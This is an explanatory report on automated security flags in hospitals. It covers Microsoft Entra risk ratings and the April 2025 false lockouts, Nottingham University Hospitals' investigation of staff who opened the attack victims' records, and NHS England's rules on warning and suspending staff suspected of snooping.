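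1. ID Protection collects signals. An unfamiliar device, browser or location raises login risk, and so do two logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time. A password that turns up in stolen data raises account risk.
2. It turns the signals into a low, medium or high rating.
3. At each login it passes the ratings to Conditional Access, which looks for a matching rule, such as "if account risk is high, block access".
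4. Depending on the rule, the user gets in, has to give a second proof of identity, has to change their password, or gets no access at all.

A high rating means Microsoft is highly confident that an intruder has compromised the account. A medium rating means moderate anomalies and less confidence, and a low rating means weaker signs still. Microsoft defines these ratings without percentages, and D'Haese (2021), in *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, a detection rule for the security company Elastic, notes that Microsoft gives no specific details of how it calculates risk. A hospital therefore cannot work out in advance how many of its high ratings will be wrong. A hospital with a cheaper licence may not learn the reason for a score either, because Microsoft shows it many alerts only as "Additional risk detected".

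The service would probably rate our nurse's login on the unfamiliar ward as low risk, since she is using a hospital computer on a network that the hospital can mark as trusted. It would probably give the same rating to a colleague who logs in to snoop, because it only checks who is logging in.

Medium and high ratings stay in place until someone clears them, so a high rating combined with a blocking rule keeps the nurse locked out until then. By contrast, a flag in a privacy officer's queue can wait a week while she keeps working.

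### The lockouts of 19 April

An app keeps a refresh token to renew a user's access without asking for the password each time. Anyone who copies the token may be able to use the account, so Microsoft normally logs only metadata about these tokens. On Friday 18 April 2025, it discovered that it had been logging the tokens themselves for a small percentage of users. It corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens to protect those users, but doing so accidentally produced alerts that their credentials might have leaked. Microsoft gave this explanation in a statement to customers, which Office 365 IT Pros reproduced in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025).

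That article's writer was among those locked out. At 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, just after 6 a.m. in Britain, a Microsoft process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation to the writer's tenant (an organisation's own section of the service). At 05:01 the application cancelled the account's refresh tokens. The reason shown in the list of risky users was "leaked credentials".

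Microsoft said the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the writer's log and BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* both date the lockouts to Saturday. The hours Microsoft gave match the log, so it probably got the date wrong.

Many administrators blamed the new application, as did Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Microsoft's statement did not mention the application. Both explanations may be right, because the log shows the application cancelling tokens, as Microsoft said its team had done. Perhaps the team used a tool built for leaked passwords, which then raised its usual alert.

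Nobody published a total number of locked accounts. BleepingComputer collected posts from Reddit, where an administrator at an IT services company wrote that about a third of its accounts had been locked, and a security monitoring company reported over 20,000 notifications overnight from its customers. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* had only about half a dozen blocked accounts, and Office 365 IT Pros had one. The forum posts are unverified, people with serious trouble are more likely to post, and 20,000 notifications need not mean 20,000 accounts. The reports still leave little doubt that one fault hit many separate organisations within hours.

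Microsoft gave different explanations to administrators who asked for help. A support engineer told one that the rollout of the new application had caused the lockout, and took an hour to change the support ticket from a compromise to a lockout. Another administrator was told about a regional outage, although there was no record of one. Office 365 IT Pros checked the service health page and found no notice of a problem. Microsoft later told BleepingComputer that it had notified all affected customers, and it promised those customers a review of the incident.

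### Who could check the alert

A privacy officer who doubts a flag on a record can check the rota or call the ward. The administrators could not make a similar check, because any proof that a password had leaked would have been in Microsoft's collection of stolen data. They could only look for signs that it had not leaked. The accounts had unique passwords and no suspicious logins, and Have I Been Pwned, a public service that lists breached accounts, had no match for them. Petri reports that the lockouts also affected people who logged in without passwords. This evidence suggested a false alarm but could not prove one for any particular account.

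The explanation on the screen made things worse. "Leaked credentials" is much easier to understand than a list of feature contributions, but it was wrong. According to Microsoft's current documentation, this alert appears only after the software has matched stolen credentials to the customer's current passwords, and its rating is always high because the leak is verified. In April 2025 the alert apparently went out without such a match, and people who knew what the label was supposed to mean had more reason to believe it than people who didn't.

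The lockouts required both Microsoft's false rating and a rule that acted on it. One administrator received error code 53003, which indicated that a Conditional Access rule had refused the login. Microsoft produced the score, and the customer had chosen what a high score would do. This division also matters in European data protection law.

Before Microsoft's explanation was widely known, Ulrich (2025), in the security podcast *SANS Stormcast Monday, April 21st*, advised administrators not to ignore the alerts, and probably to ask users to change their passwords. But he thought few organisations could function with a third of their users suddenly disabled, so they might need a workaround to keep those accounts working.

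### Getting back in

Users could restore their own access by resetting their password, if their organisation had set this up. Administrators could also mark a user as safe. Petri advised them to check when the rating had last changed and clear only the accounts that fitted the incident, because clearing every high rating might also let in a real intruder.

Microsoft requires the security operator role to dismiss a rating and the user administrator role to reset someone else's password. At six on the Saturday morning of a holiday weekend, a ward might have struggled to reach anyone with either role. An administrator could instead switch off the blocking rule for everyone, which is quicker than clearing hundreds of accounts but also stops the rule from blocking accounts that intruders have taken over.

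When an administrator dismisses a user's risk, the system records "Admin dismissed all risk for user". An investigator can see from this that someone overruled the software, but would need a separate note to learn why.

Microsoft also recommends keeping "break-glass accounts", which are emergency administrator logins that the organisation exempts from its own rules so that someone can repair the settings if every administrator is locked out. They have little to do with break-glass access to a patient's record, and a nurse cannot use one to look up a patient's allergies.

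Users may not know that they can ask for a review. Creighton University's help page, *Account Blocked due to Suspicious Activity*, states that the lockout is "imposed by Microsoft and cannot be bypassed". The university tells users to change their password and allow up to 15 minutes for the high rating to clear. Microsoft gives administrators several ways to lift a high rating, so the page seems to understate what the university can do. The page also lists an innocent cause of lockouts, logging in through a virtual private network, which hides the user's usual location.

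### Whether patients came to harm

None of the accounts of the April lockouts named a hospital or described an effect on care. This is only weak evidence that no patient was affected, because the people posting were IT administrators, and ward staff who lost access for an hour may have made phone calls, used paper and never reported the problem.

Health services depend on Entra ID. According to NHSmail's *Multi-Factor Authentication Conditional Access Service Overview*, NHSmail, the email service that many NHS organisations share, uses Conditional Access to ask for a second proof of identity. A false rating there could affect staff at many hospitals on the same morning, whereas a badly designed co-worker rule affects only the hospital that uses it. A nurse who lost access to email might still be able to read patient records, since the record system may have its own login, but the risk is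 greater where staff use one login for both.

Published cases of clinicians being locked out of their accounts because of a mistaken risk rating are hard to find. In the closest documented case, from February 2016, an automated security tool interrupted care by disrupting a monitor rather than locking an account. Healthcare Dive reports that antivirus software was running hourly scans on a computer used during heart procedures. During one, the screen went black, and the team had to restart the system while the patient lay sedated for five minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, the patient was unharmed. Investigators blamed the customer for installing the antivirus software incorrectly.

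More evidence exists about what happens when clinicians lose access for other reasons. Swiss physicians surveyed for *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* described record systems that crashed or stopped responding. In one case, staff could not load surgical patients into the system at night, when no technical support was available, and operations started up to 90 minutes late. In another, a blood order failed in an emergency, so the patient received O-negative blood instead of a fully matched transfusion. These were ordinary technical failures, but a doctor locked out by a security rule would be missing the same information. Locking out one person does less damage than a crash because a colleague can still log in, but locking out a third of the staff begins to resemble a crash.

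### Blocking and its alternatives

The harm from a false rating depends heavily on the response the hospital has chosen.

| Response | What a wrongly rated nurse has to do | Effect on an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Record the risk only | Nothing | None until someone reads the report |
| Ask for a second proof | Use her phone, card or security key | Keeps them out unless they control a second proof |
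| Force a password change | Give a second proof, then choose a new password | The same, and the stolen password stops working |
| Cancel open sessions | Log in again | Ends a session they have stolen |
| Block | Reach an administrator | Keeps them out |

Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* acknowledges that blocking sometimes stops legitimate users from doing what they need to do, and calls letting users clear the risk themselves a better solution. In a false alarm like April's, clearing the risk would probably take the nurse a few minutes, while a block could lock her out for the rest of the shift.

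Some security guidance is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *USR*, part of its blueprint for secure cloud systems, includes a rule that blocks high-risk users, though the agency does not present its settings as prescriptive. Tenable's *5.2.2.8 (L2) Ensure 'sign-in risk' is blocked for medium and high risk* recommends blocking medium-risk logins as well, to keep out unauthorised people and compromised devices. A hospital that followed Tenable's advice would refuse staff access because of anomalies that Microsoft itself rates with less confidence.

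However, users can clear a rating themselves only if they have already registered a second proof of identity. Anyone who has not is blocked and needs an administrator's help. Changing a password outside the steps the rule sets does not clear the rating. A nurse whose phone is in her locker can quickly fetch it, but hospitals can make this easier by accepting something that staff carry on shift. NHSmail's *MFA Admin Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes NHS smartcards as one option, although they work only for web applications.

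### The case for acting quickly

When Microsoft (2016) introduced automatic lockdown for organisations, it said the main advantage was protecting an account before a thief could use the stolen password. It was then detecting more than 10 million attacks on credentials every day, far too many for people to examine one by one. Microsoft's *Identity under attack*, from October 2026, still argues that threats are developing too fast for manual defences to keep up. The company sells the automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but recent attacks support it.

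Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* describes intruders who posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to approve a login or enter their details on a fake page. The intruders then downloaded files for hours and sometimes days, in some cases at fewer than 1,000 an hour. At 500 files an hour, an intruder would have taken 4,000 by the time an administrator read the alert at the end of an eight-hour shift. In a hospital, those files could include referral letters and clinic lists.

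These intruders also registered their own phone numbers or authenticator apps, which could let them pass a later request for a second proof of identity. That is a reason to block the account, and Microsoft advises administrators to block a user if they suspect that the attacker could reset the password or provide the second proof.

The argument for speed is weaker when the only evidence is a leaked password. ID Protection checks for leaked credentials offline, after login, and these alerts can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. When an alert may already be two days old, a ten-minute call to the ward adds little risk, especially if there is no sign that anyone else has used the account. Nobody could make that call for a thousand accounts at once, but a thousand sudden leaks among people with nothing in common would be a good reason to suspect the supplier's alerts before locking out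 the night shift. A hospital could ask clinical staff for a second proof of identity straight away and block them without review only when there are signs that an intruder is using the account.

### Microsoft's new default rule

Microsoft has since taken over more of the decision. It retired its older risk rules on 1 October 2026, and Marcussen (2026), in *MC1507808*, reported that Microsoft would switch on a replacement for eligible customers from the week of 28 October unless they opted out. When an account has a high risk rating, the new rule makes users with passwords give a second proof of identity and then change their password, and makes users without passwords log in again. A repeat of April would therefore interrupt most users instead of locking them out. A hospital that kept its own blocking rule for the same users could still lock them out, since Microsoft warns that the two rules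 conflict.

Customers can switch the default rule off or exempt particular users, but Microsoft does not let them delete it. Entra Diff's *Managed Policies* (2026) records that Microsoft also gave customers less time to decide, cutting the minimum trial period for such rules from 45 days to 30 and the advance notice from 28 days to 14. During the trial, the software logs what the rule would have done but does not enforce it. A month-long trial is unlikely to reveal a rare fault like the one in April 2025, but it gives a hospital time to find staff who have no second proof of identity registered before the rule blocks one of them during a shift.

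## Nottingham: investigating everyone who opened three patients' records

In most of the cases so far, software raised the flag or refused the access. Nottingham University Hospitals, an NHS trust with about 19,000 staff, used its audit logs to identify everyone who had opened the records of three patients killed in a widely reported attack, then investigated each person. In effect, the trust flagged every access to those records. Because people followed up the flags, the case gives an idea of how many were false, which the Liverpool and Vanderbilt studies could not provide.

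On 13 June 2023 a man stabbed Barnaby Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates to death in Nottingham, then drove a van into three other people, who survived with serious injuries. All six went to the emergency department at the trust's Queen's Medical Centre. Manjeet Shehmar, the trust's medical director, led the later investigation and described it in three statements to the Nottingham Inquiry, the public inquiry into the attacks. The trust's leaders considered each statement before she submitted it, so the statements give the employer's side. The inquiry's findings are due in spring 2027, according to Healthcare Management's *Nottingham attacks' families call for meeting with PM*.

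Shehmar (2025) writes in *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that the trust took no special steps to protect the victims' records after the attack, relying on role-based access control and its logs. Of the five core systems staff used, only Careflow had its own warning. It appeared at login, but not when staff opened a particular record, and said they could face discipline for opening the records of patients not in their care. The trust already knew it had a problem with snooping, because its data protection officer had been raising the matter with the audit committee since at least 2023.

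### Four months from the first request to the first check

The process began when the bereaved families' solicitor asked a different trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, who had opened the records. Some of that trust's staff worked in the emergency department, so on 4 October 2024 it asked Nottingham University Hospitals to search the logs for those staff. The hospital searched in November, found none of them and closed the case. Nobody seems to have used the search to check the hospital's own staff.

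In December the other trust identified a doctor who worked for both organisations. Its medical director was also making enquiries about a doctor, without mentioning the attack, and for weeks neither trust realised there were two enquiries. The doctor was on the hospital's list of temporary staff and had no line manager there, so it was unclear who should ask for an explanation. When the hospital examined the logs in February 2025, it found that the doctor had opened all three records during a night shift in acute medicine on 19 June 2023, about six days after the patients died. The trust publishes outcomes only as totals, so its finding on this doctor is not public.

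Jeremy Lewis then checked the Careflow log for other suspicious names. He is the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person every NHS body appoints to protect patients' confidentiality. On 12 February 2025 he judged whether each person in the log was likely to have been involved in the patient's care, and estimated that 20 to 30 accesses were probably improper. The review took him a day, but he did it 131 days after the first request and 20 months after the attack. Barnaby Webber's mother told LBC, in *More NHS staff sacked over access to Nottingham attack victims' medical records*, that the snooping came to light only because the families insisted, and the hospital's timeline supports her account.

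### The interview, the checks and the outside investigator

The hospital did not discipline anyone on the strength of Lewis's estimate. It set up a review in two stages, which began on 20 February 2025:

1. The hospital listed everyone who had opened one of the records, and each person's manager interviewed them using a six-page form. The manager asked why they had opened the record, whether anyone else was involved, what they did with the information, what they understood of the rules, and whether anyone had spoken to them about snooping before. The manager then added an opinion on whether the access was legitimate.
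2. A group of five people read the forms twice a week. It consisted of Lewis, two deputy medical directors, the deputy chief nurse and the head of employee relations. They checked the answers against shift patterns, lists of the staff who had cared for the patient, and the person's role. They could ask for more detail and did not have to accept the manager's opinion.
3. If the group could verify the account, it closed the case. Otherwise the case went to the second stage, a formal investigation by an outside human resources consultant.
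4. A senior manager read the consultant's report and either closed the case or sent it to a disciplinary hearing.

People who reached the second stage received written terms of reference and had access to representation and wellbeing support. The trust first planned to appoint its former head of human resources as investigator, but doubted that she would count as independent and chose an outside firm, Capsticks.

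The checks in step 2 probably mattered more than the interviews, because a rota doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. After 20 months, a nurse may not remember why she opened one record among dozens on a shift, and a snooper has had time to invent a reason. Our nurse on the unfamiliar ward would probably leave the process at this point, because the medication record would show what she had done for the patient. She would still have to explain herself to her manager, who might not know she had been moved if they managed her usual ward.

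### How many of the flags were false

| Date | Position on the three dead patients' records |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Lewis estimates 20 to 30 improper accesses |
| 6 March 2025 | About 24 staff due to go to the second stage |
| 10 July 2025 | 98 people had opened the records: 50 cleared, 47 sent to the second stage |
| 19 February 2026 | 50 cleared, 48 sent to the second stage, of whom nine had since been cleared |
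| 21 May 2026 | 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings, two first written warnings |
| October 2026 | 15 dismissals, 15 final written warnings, two first written warnings |

The February 2026 figures come from Shehmar (2026), *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*, the May outcomes from Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*, and the October totals from Formosa Deportiva's *Fifteen NHS staff sacked after accessing medical records of Valdo Calocane victims*. LBC describes the 15 dismissals as "a further 15", which would make 26 in all. A total of 15 is more likely, because Formosa Deportiva's report gives that as the number so far and mentions the 11 from May separately.

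By February 2026 the hospital had cleared 59 of the 98 people, so at least 60% of the flags were false. If the other 39 had all snooped, the rule's precision would be 40%. If only the 25 people punished by May had snooped, it would be about 26%, assuming they were all among the original 98. Some cases may never be clearly settled, because eight people left the trust before their hearings.

Either figure is far better than the 0.9% for the hypothetical hospital group's detector. The rule had a big advantage because someone had already picked out three patients whom staff were unusually likely to be curious about. The patients also died on arrival or soon afterwards, so few people needed their records. Even so, most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. *Over 90 hospital staff accessed Nottingham attack victims' records*, published by Healthcare Management in March 2025, gave the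 early count before the hospital had separated proper accesses from improper ones, and a reader could easily have taken it for the number of snoopers.

A precision of 26% to 40% is high enough to justify interviewing people, but not punishing or removing them before anyone has checked. In September 2026, NHS England ordered trusts to immediately suspend staff suspected of snooping. If the hospital had treated every name in the log as a suspect, it would have suspended at least 59 people whom it later cleared.

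Lewis's estimate was close to the number of people later punished, but it counted accesses rather than people, and he had seen only one system's log. A list with the right number of people could still include the wrong ones. The longer review was needed to decide whom to discipline, and it cleared nine of the people still under suspicion after the first stage.

### What the review cost in time

Fifteen months passed between the first interviews and the first announced outcomes. Most of the outside investigator's reports were ready by late June 2025, but the trust had held only two hearings by mid-January 2026, so the investigator was not the main cause of the delay. The nine people cleared at the second stage may have waited up to 11 months.

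The trust has a quicker procedure for employees who admit an allegation, but it does not apply where dismissal is possible, so every case that went beyond the investigation needed a hearing. Doctors faced a panel of five, chaired by the chief financial officer and including another doctor. Other staff faced a panel of three, chaired by a senior nurse manager. The trust said it wanted consistent penalties. The 11 people dismissed by May included four nurses but no doctors, while four doctors and five nurses received final warnings, according to Patel in *Attacks survivors 'not considered' after data breach*. Without the details of each case, nobody outside the trust can tell whether the doctors' conduct was less serious or their panels were more lenient.

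### The people the first search missed

A rule that flags everyone who opened a record can catch every snooper only if the logs are complete. The trust ran 455 IT systems at the time and had searched only the five core ones, mostly because the others held no patient data or served particular departments. Because of concerns about gaps, it searched those five again in October 2025, including parts it had left out, and added four more systems.

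The new search found another 50 people who had opened the dead patients' records, according to *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026). The first search had found only about two thirds of the 148 people now known. By May 2026 Lewis had cleared eight of the 50 because they had completed a clinical task in the system concerned. Five others had gone to formal investigation, and the rest were still in the first stage. Lewis was looking for the same kind of link between employee and patient that the Michigan software finds automatically, and finding one spared those eight people a long wait.

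The hospital's search had also covered too few patients. It did not look at the survivors' records until a solicitor for two of them, Wayne Birkett and Sharon Miller, wrote in March 2025. Patel reports that Shehmar apologised and told the inquiry that the trust had been focused on those who died. The trust has since defined a high-profile case so that staff will pass such cases to senior managers sooner. The definition covers incidents that attract publicity and could damage the trust's reputation. This is an odd test for a patient's privacy, because it excludes a patient whom only the neighbours are talking about.

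Adding the survivors made the task much larger, because they went on receiving treatment and many staff had good reasons to open their records. By 5 May 2026 the trust had 164 people in the first stage of review for these records. It had finished 142 of the reviews, clearing 81 people and sending 61 to formal investigation. The second search added another 542 people, whose cases it had not yet started to examine. Shehmar expects many of them to have had a legitimate reason.

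That makes at least 706 people for three survivors, an average of at least 235 each. If all 61 people under formal investigation had snooped, and nobody else had, a rule flagging everyone who opened these records would have a precision of about 9%. The same rule therefore works much worse for a patient who stays in hospital than for one who dies in the emergency department. A hospital could narrow it by excluding people with a recorded clinical task, or by focusing on accesses after a patient's death or between periods of treatment.

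The last few interviews can also take as long as all the rest. The trust finished only three of the first-stage reviews for survivors' records between 19 February and 5 May 2026. Some of the staff still to be interviewed were on maternity leave. Others had left, and the trust could not find them or got no reply.

### Whether the families could check the clearances

According to The Independent's *Claims hospital staff accessed medical records ‘sickening’*, the families accepted that some staff needed the records but were less willing to take the hospital's word on which staff did. Barnaby Webber's parents wanted everyone on the list to face a disciplinary investigation. The trust refused because it had already cleared 50 of them, and at first offered to recheck a random sample. It later hired a barrister, Robin Hopkins, to review every decision to clear someone at the first stage.

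Hopkins found the process careful and saw no reason to reopen any of the 50 cases. His findings are useful evidence that the hospital was not simply protecting its staff, although it was paying him. He also concluded that the hospital had identified every access to the records it audited, but a few months later the second search found 50 more people. A reviewer who checks an organisation's decisions about the people on a list can easily miss a fault in how it compiled the list.

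One person was cleared after opening a record for teaching, which shows how much the outcome depends on the meaning of "legitimate". Hopkins accepted that the access was in good faith and for a very limited purpose, but the trust has since told the team that staff should not use records for education if they were not involved in the patient's care. The families also questioned accesses for research and audit. Shehmar replied that the hospital had 589 studies open to new participants and recruited 56 people on the day of the attack, so researchers were looking through records to find suitable patients. That makes such an access plausible, but the study's own screening log would be needed to show that a particular researcher had a reason to open a particular record.

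The names, job roles and reasons were in confidential annexes to Hopkins's report. The trust refused to give these to the families, citing its employees' data rights. In October 2025 it gave the families an anonymous table with each person's type of job and the reason for clearing that person, and in January 2026 it added each person's seniority and the dates and times of access. The later version is much more useful because a family can't check a reason like "direct care" on its own, but with the times, relatives who were at the hospital might notice that a treatment supposedly took place after the patient had died. The trust now plans to offer the same detail in the remaining cases.

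The survivors' solicitor said in Mondaq's *Nottingham Attacks Survivors’ Solicitor Responds To Unlawful Access Of Victims’ Medical Records* that he and his clients had still not received full details of the investigations.

The Information Commissioner's Office also gave the families little help at first. In February 2025 it told the trust it would take no further action, because British data protection law covers only living people and the patients were dead when staff opened their records. It suggested that the trust consider going to the police. After the dismissals, the regulator said it would assess any evidence the trust provided and consider whether to open criminal investigations, according to *NHS trust sacks staff over attacks victims' records*.

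### A password prompt and a monitoring system

The review found that receptionists at the main entrance had the same access as ward receptionists. The hospital could fix this quickly, and the trust restricted the entrance receptionists to non-clinical information. Restricting access to individual patients' records has been harder. Careflow could hide a patient's address and contact details, but the trust never used this feature because it did not work properly with other systems and could have endangered patients. Careflow's replacement, Nervecentre, had no way to restrict a record.

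In May 2026, Nervecentre was testing a feature that will let a senior user mark a record as restricted. Anyone who then opens the record will have to enter their password, and each access will go into a separate log. This should stop people from using a computer that a colleague has left logged in, and it makes them pause. But Shehmar's description does not mention asking for a reason, so a reviewer would know that someone opened the record deliberately, but not why. The trust rejected another of the supplier's ideas, which was to respond to sudden spikes in the number of people looking up a patient. Such a spike could come from gossip or from an emergency team treating the patient.

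The trust was sceptical about automated monitoring in July 2025. Shehmar pointed out that its databases gained 350 million rows and had another 150 million updates every day. These figures overstate the difficulty, since most of those changes are presumably not people opening records. Her stronger objection was that someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether a person's role fits the patient's condition and treatment. Some years earlier, the trust had looked at a monitoring product called FairWarning and decided it was ineffective because it produced too many results.

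In January 2026 the trust nevertheless agreed to pay for Imprivata's Patient Privacy Intelligence, which raises alerts about suspicious access. It is probably a later version of FairWarning, which Shehmar calls a "patient privacy intelligence tool". A neighbouring trust, Sherwood Forest Hospitals, already uses it. The information governance team there reviews the alerts and passes the worrying ones to digital specialists, who decide which to send to human resources. Shehmar had heard that the tool also helped find staff with more access than they should have, a problem a hospital can correct without accusing anyone.

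Nottingham's version is due to cover three heavily used systems, but the investigation had to search nine. Someone who looks only at a patient's scans, for instance, might not trigger an alert. The trust intends to switch on the alerts first and then decide how many people it needs to review them, although Vanderbilt's figures suggest that reviewers' time will be the main limit. Shehmar expects a backlog at the start. Alerts could sit in it for weeks, whether they concern a nurse who did nothing wrong or a colleague who is still reading the record improperly.

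## Acting on a flag: warning emails and immediate suspension

Nottingham University Hospitals spent months finding out why people had opened the records before it disciplined anyone. A hospital can also act on the same day the system flags an employee. It can send the employee a warning, which does little harm if the flag is wrong, or suspend them, which does much more harm. An American hospital tested warning emails in 2018. In September 2026, NHS England told every trust in England to suspend suspects immediately.

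### An email on the same night

John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai describe the email trial in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*. It ran from January to July 2018 at a large academic medical centre. The centre's monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. The same night, 219 of them got an email saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The hospital waited until the trial was over to discipline both groups, so that punishment would not affect the comparison.

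| | Email that night | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Further violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

Going from 40% to 2% is a reduction of about 95%. The last row suggests that the email mainly stopped people from returning to a record they had already opened. The 90 repeat offenders went back an average of 3.6 times each, nearly always to the same record, so they seem to have been following one person's case rather than browsing. The Michigan software would have missed this because it counts a repeat access as explained. The trial is much weaker evidence that an email stops people from looking up somebody new, since only 13 violations in the group without emails involved a different patient.

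The comparison harmed patients' privacy. The hospital's software recorded 326 further intrusions by staff whom the hospital had already caught once and chosen not to warn. Michigan State University exempted the study from ethical review because the researchers used no identifiable private information.

The result comes from one hospital, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to records. The researchers call the trial "nonrandomized" but write that the 219 employees were "randomly selected". If somebody chose who got the email, the two groups may have differed from the start, although it is hard to imagine a difference large enough to explain the whole result. The methods section also includes an unrelated sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably from another paper.

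A bigger gap, for anyone worried about innocent staff, is that the results include only accesses the hospital later confirmed as violations. Either the software made no mistakes in seven months, which would be extraordinary, or the researchers left out flagged employees who turned out to have a good reason. The trial therefore doesn't show how many innocent people would get a warning email, or whether it would make them reluctant to open records they need.

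For our nurse, the email would probably be a minor annoyance. It would arrive after she had opened the record, so it could not delay the medicines. Vanderbilt's pop-up, by contrast, appeared before users opened the record, and 18.6% of them gave up. The email's wording would be accurate, because the software had no information about her purpose, and she could reply with the name of the ward. But a hospital could not email everyone it flagged if its detector were as imprecise as the hypothetical hospital group's, because it would send 9,999 mistaken emails a day and staff would soon delete them unread.

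### NHS England's guidance and its revision

In June 2026, about 40 staff at Cambridge University Hospitals opened the record of a three-year-old boy hurt in a zoo's crocodile enclosure. The trust began checking which of them had a legitimate reason, according to LBC's *Probe after 40 NHS staff accessed medical records of boy hurt*. On 8 July, NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, wrote to trusts about recent cases of this kind. In the letter, *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, he asked them to educate staff and take a "tough approach" to those who broke the rules. Trusts also received posters and screensavers with the slogan "Don't let curiosity kill your career".

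*Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, issued with the letter, gave information governance staff a list of warning signs. These include opening a colleague's, neighbour's or long-inactive record, opening several records with the same surname, and opening children's records without having a child-related role. Another sign is a record being opened unusually often in a short time. Nottingham had rejected alerts of this kind because an emergency team can set them off, and the team that treated the boy in Cambridge might well have done so. NHS England says the signs "may suggest" unlawful access, and using them to choose what to check is sensible.

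Doctors objected to a different part, the rule in NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records* against opening records out of "personal or professional curiosity". Pye (2026), in *NHS staff face prison or sacking for unlawfully accessing patient records*, reported the same wording. A doctor who sends a patient to intensive care and later looks up what happened out of professional curiosity may learn that the diagnosis was wrong. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, asked for "important clarifications", and Pye reported on 19 August that NHS England had updated the guidance.

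NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* (last edited on 18 September) rules out only personal curiosity as a reason for opening records. Staff may open records for complaints, reviews of deaths, clinical audit, teaching and reflective practice, which includes checking the outcome of care that they or their team gave. They must have a clear work purpose, look at no more than they need, and stay within what the patient would expect. Opening the wrong record by mistake while working isn't unlawful, but staff must stop reading once they notice.

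These changes are fairer to staff but make flags harder to judge. A medicines chart can prove that our nurse was treating the patient, but a doctor who reads a former patient's notes to learn from the case may leave no evidence except the log entry. A nosy colleague could leave an identical entry and give the same explanation. Emma Dmitriev, a lawyer at the Royal College of Nursing, said in July that such a defence can seem disingenuous when the patient died in a high-profile case, because staff have plenty of anonymised material to learn from. medConfidential's *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)* called the new list too wide for much the same reason. A reviewer can at least check whether the doctor's team treated the patient and how much of the record the doctor read.

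The staff guidance also treats a deliberate attempt to open a forbidden record as a type of unlawful access, even if the system blocks it. If nobody had updated the staffing data when our nurse moved, the software would wrongly refuse her access and might then flag her for trying.

### Suspension before the facts are known

Mackey's September order went to all 205 NHS trusts in England, according to Eastern Eye. NHS England's *NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended* says trusts must suspend suspects at once and cut their access to NHS computer systems during the investigation. Trusts that dismiss a doctor, nurse or other registered professional must also refer the case to that person's regulator. Mackey said suspension had to be immediate because "we cannot leave them in post with access to patients' records" during an investigation of days or weeks.

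Some cases need immediate suspension. Eastern Eye mentions an employee who opened the records of up to 179 people and another who looked up their spouse in a "potential domestic violence situation". In June, the ICO (2026) cautioned a former healthcare professional from London who had misused medical information and offered to disclose it for money. LBC reported that the records were those of the Princess of Wales. If a hospital suspects that someone is selling records or tracing a former partner, even one more afternoon of access could do serious harm.

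The American trial supports part of Mackey's argument, because 40% of the staff who got no warning committed another violation, and 27% of their further violations came within ten days. But only four of the 219 staff who got the warning email committed another. Suspending all 219 could have prevented at most four more violations, or one for every 55 suspensions. Those four came between 20 and 70 days after the first violation, so a suspension of a week or two would have ended before any of them.

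The trial compared sending an email with sending no email and did not test suspension, so this comparison is rough. Suspensions may also deter colleagues who hear about them, which the trial did not measure. Even so, Mackey compares suspension only with leaving a suspect in their job with full access, and a hospital has other choices.

A hospital can restrict the record instead of the employee. In September, East Suffolk and North Essex NHS Foundation Trust became concerned that staff had improperly opened the record of Noah Woods, a three-year-old found dead in a lake. The trust suspended ten people or removed them from direct duty, and secured the record against further access without a legitimate clinical reason, according to LBC's *NHS Trust suspends 10 staff members amid concerns over Noah Woods*. Securing the record protects the patient even if the hospital suspects the wrong people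 or has not identified everyone involved. Restricting access is easiest after a death, when few staff need the record. While a patient is still in treatment, the hospital would have to keep a break-glass override for the treating team, and some systems, including Nottingham's, could not restrict individual records.

A manager can also ask the employee why they opened the records. A decision by the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses, describes such a case at NHS Lothian in Scotland (NMC, 2026). A report listed several records that a community nurse had allegedly opened improperly, and a manager met the nurse that same day to ask why. The nurse initially denied knowing all but one of the patients, and NHS Lothian then opened a formal investigation. A nurse with a legitimate reason could have used the same meeting to point to her shift or her medicines chart. However, asking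 alerts a guilty employee to the suspicion and gives them time to prepare a story, although they usually cannot change the log.

Suspension also has no effect on people who have already left. In Bristol, at least five NHS staff may have improperly opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* (Dean, 2026) reports that the trust put two nurses and a nursing student under formal investigation and contacted former employees to ask why they had opened the records. When an access took place years ago and the log shows nothing suspicious since, taking a day to check it adds little risk.

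### When suspicion begins

The order's effect depends on what counts as suspicion. NHS England did not define this in its announcement, but mentioned that routine monitoring and audits identify suspicious activity. NHS England's *NHS rolls out new staff training to crack down on snooping*, from November, describes the rule as immediate suspension "at the point of suspicion". A trust could take this to mean that a flag is enough to suspend someone.

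No trust could keep suspending everyone its software flags. Vanderbilt's software raised more than 30,000 flags in one day, and suspensions on that scale would soon leave too few staff to treat patients. Data protection law also limits how far software may impose a penalty by itself. In practice, a person has to check something before anyone is suspended, and the fairness of the suspension depends on how good that check is.

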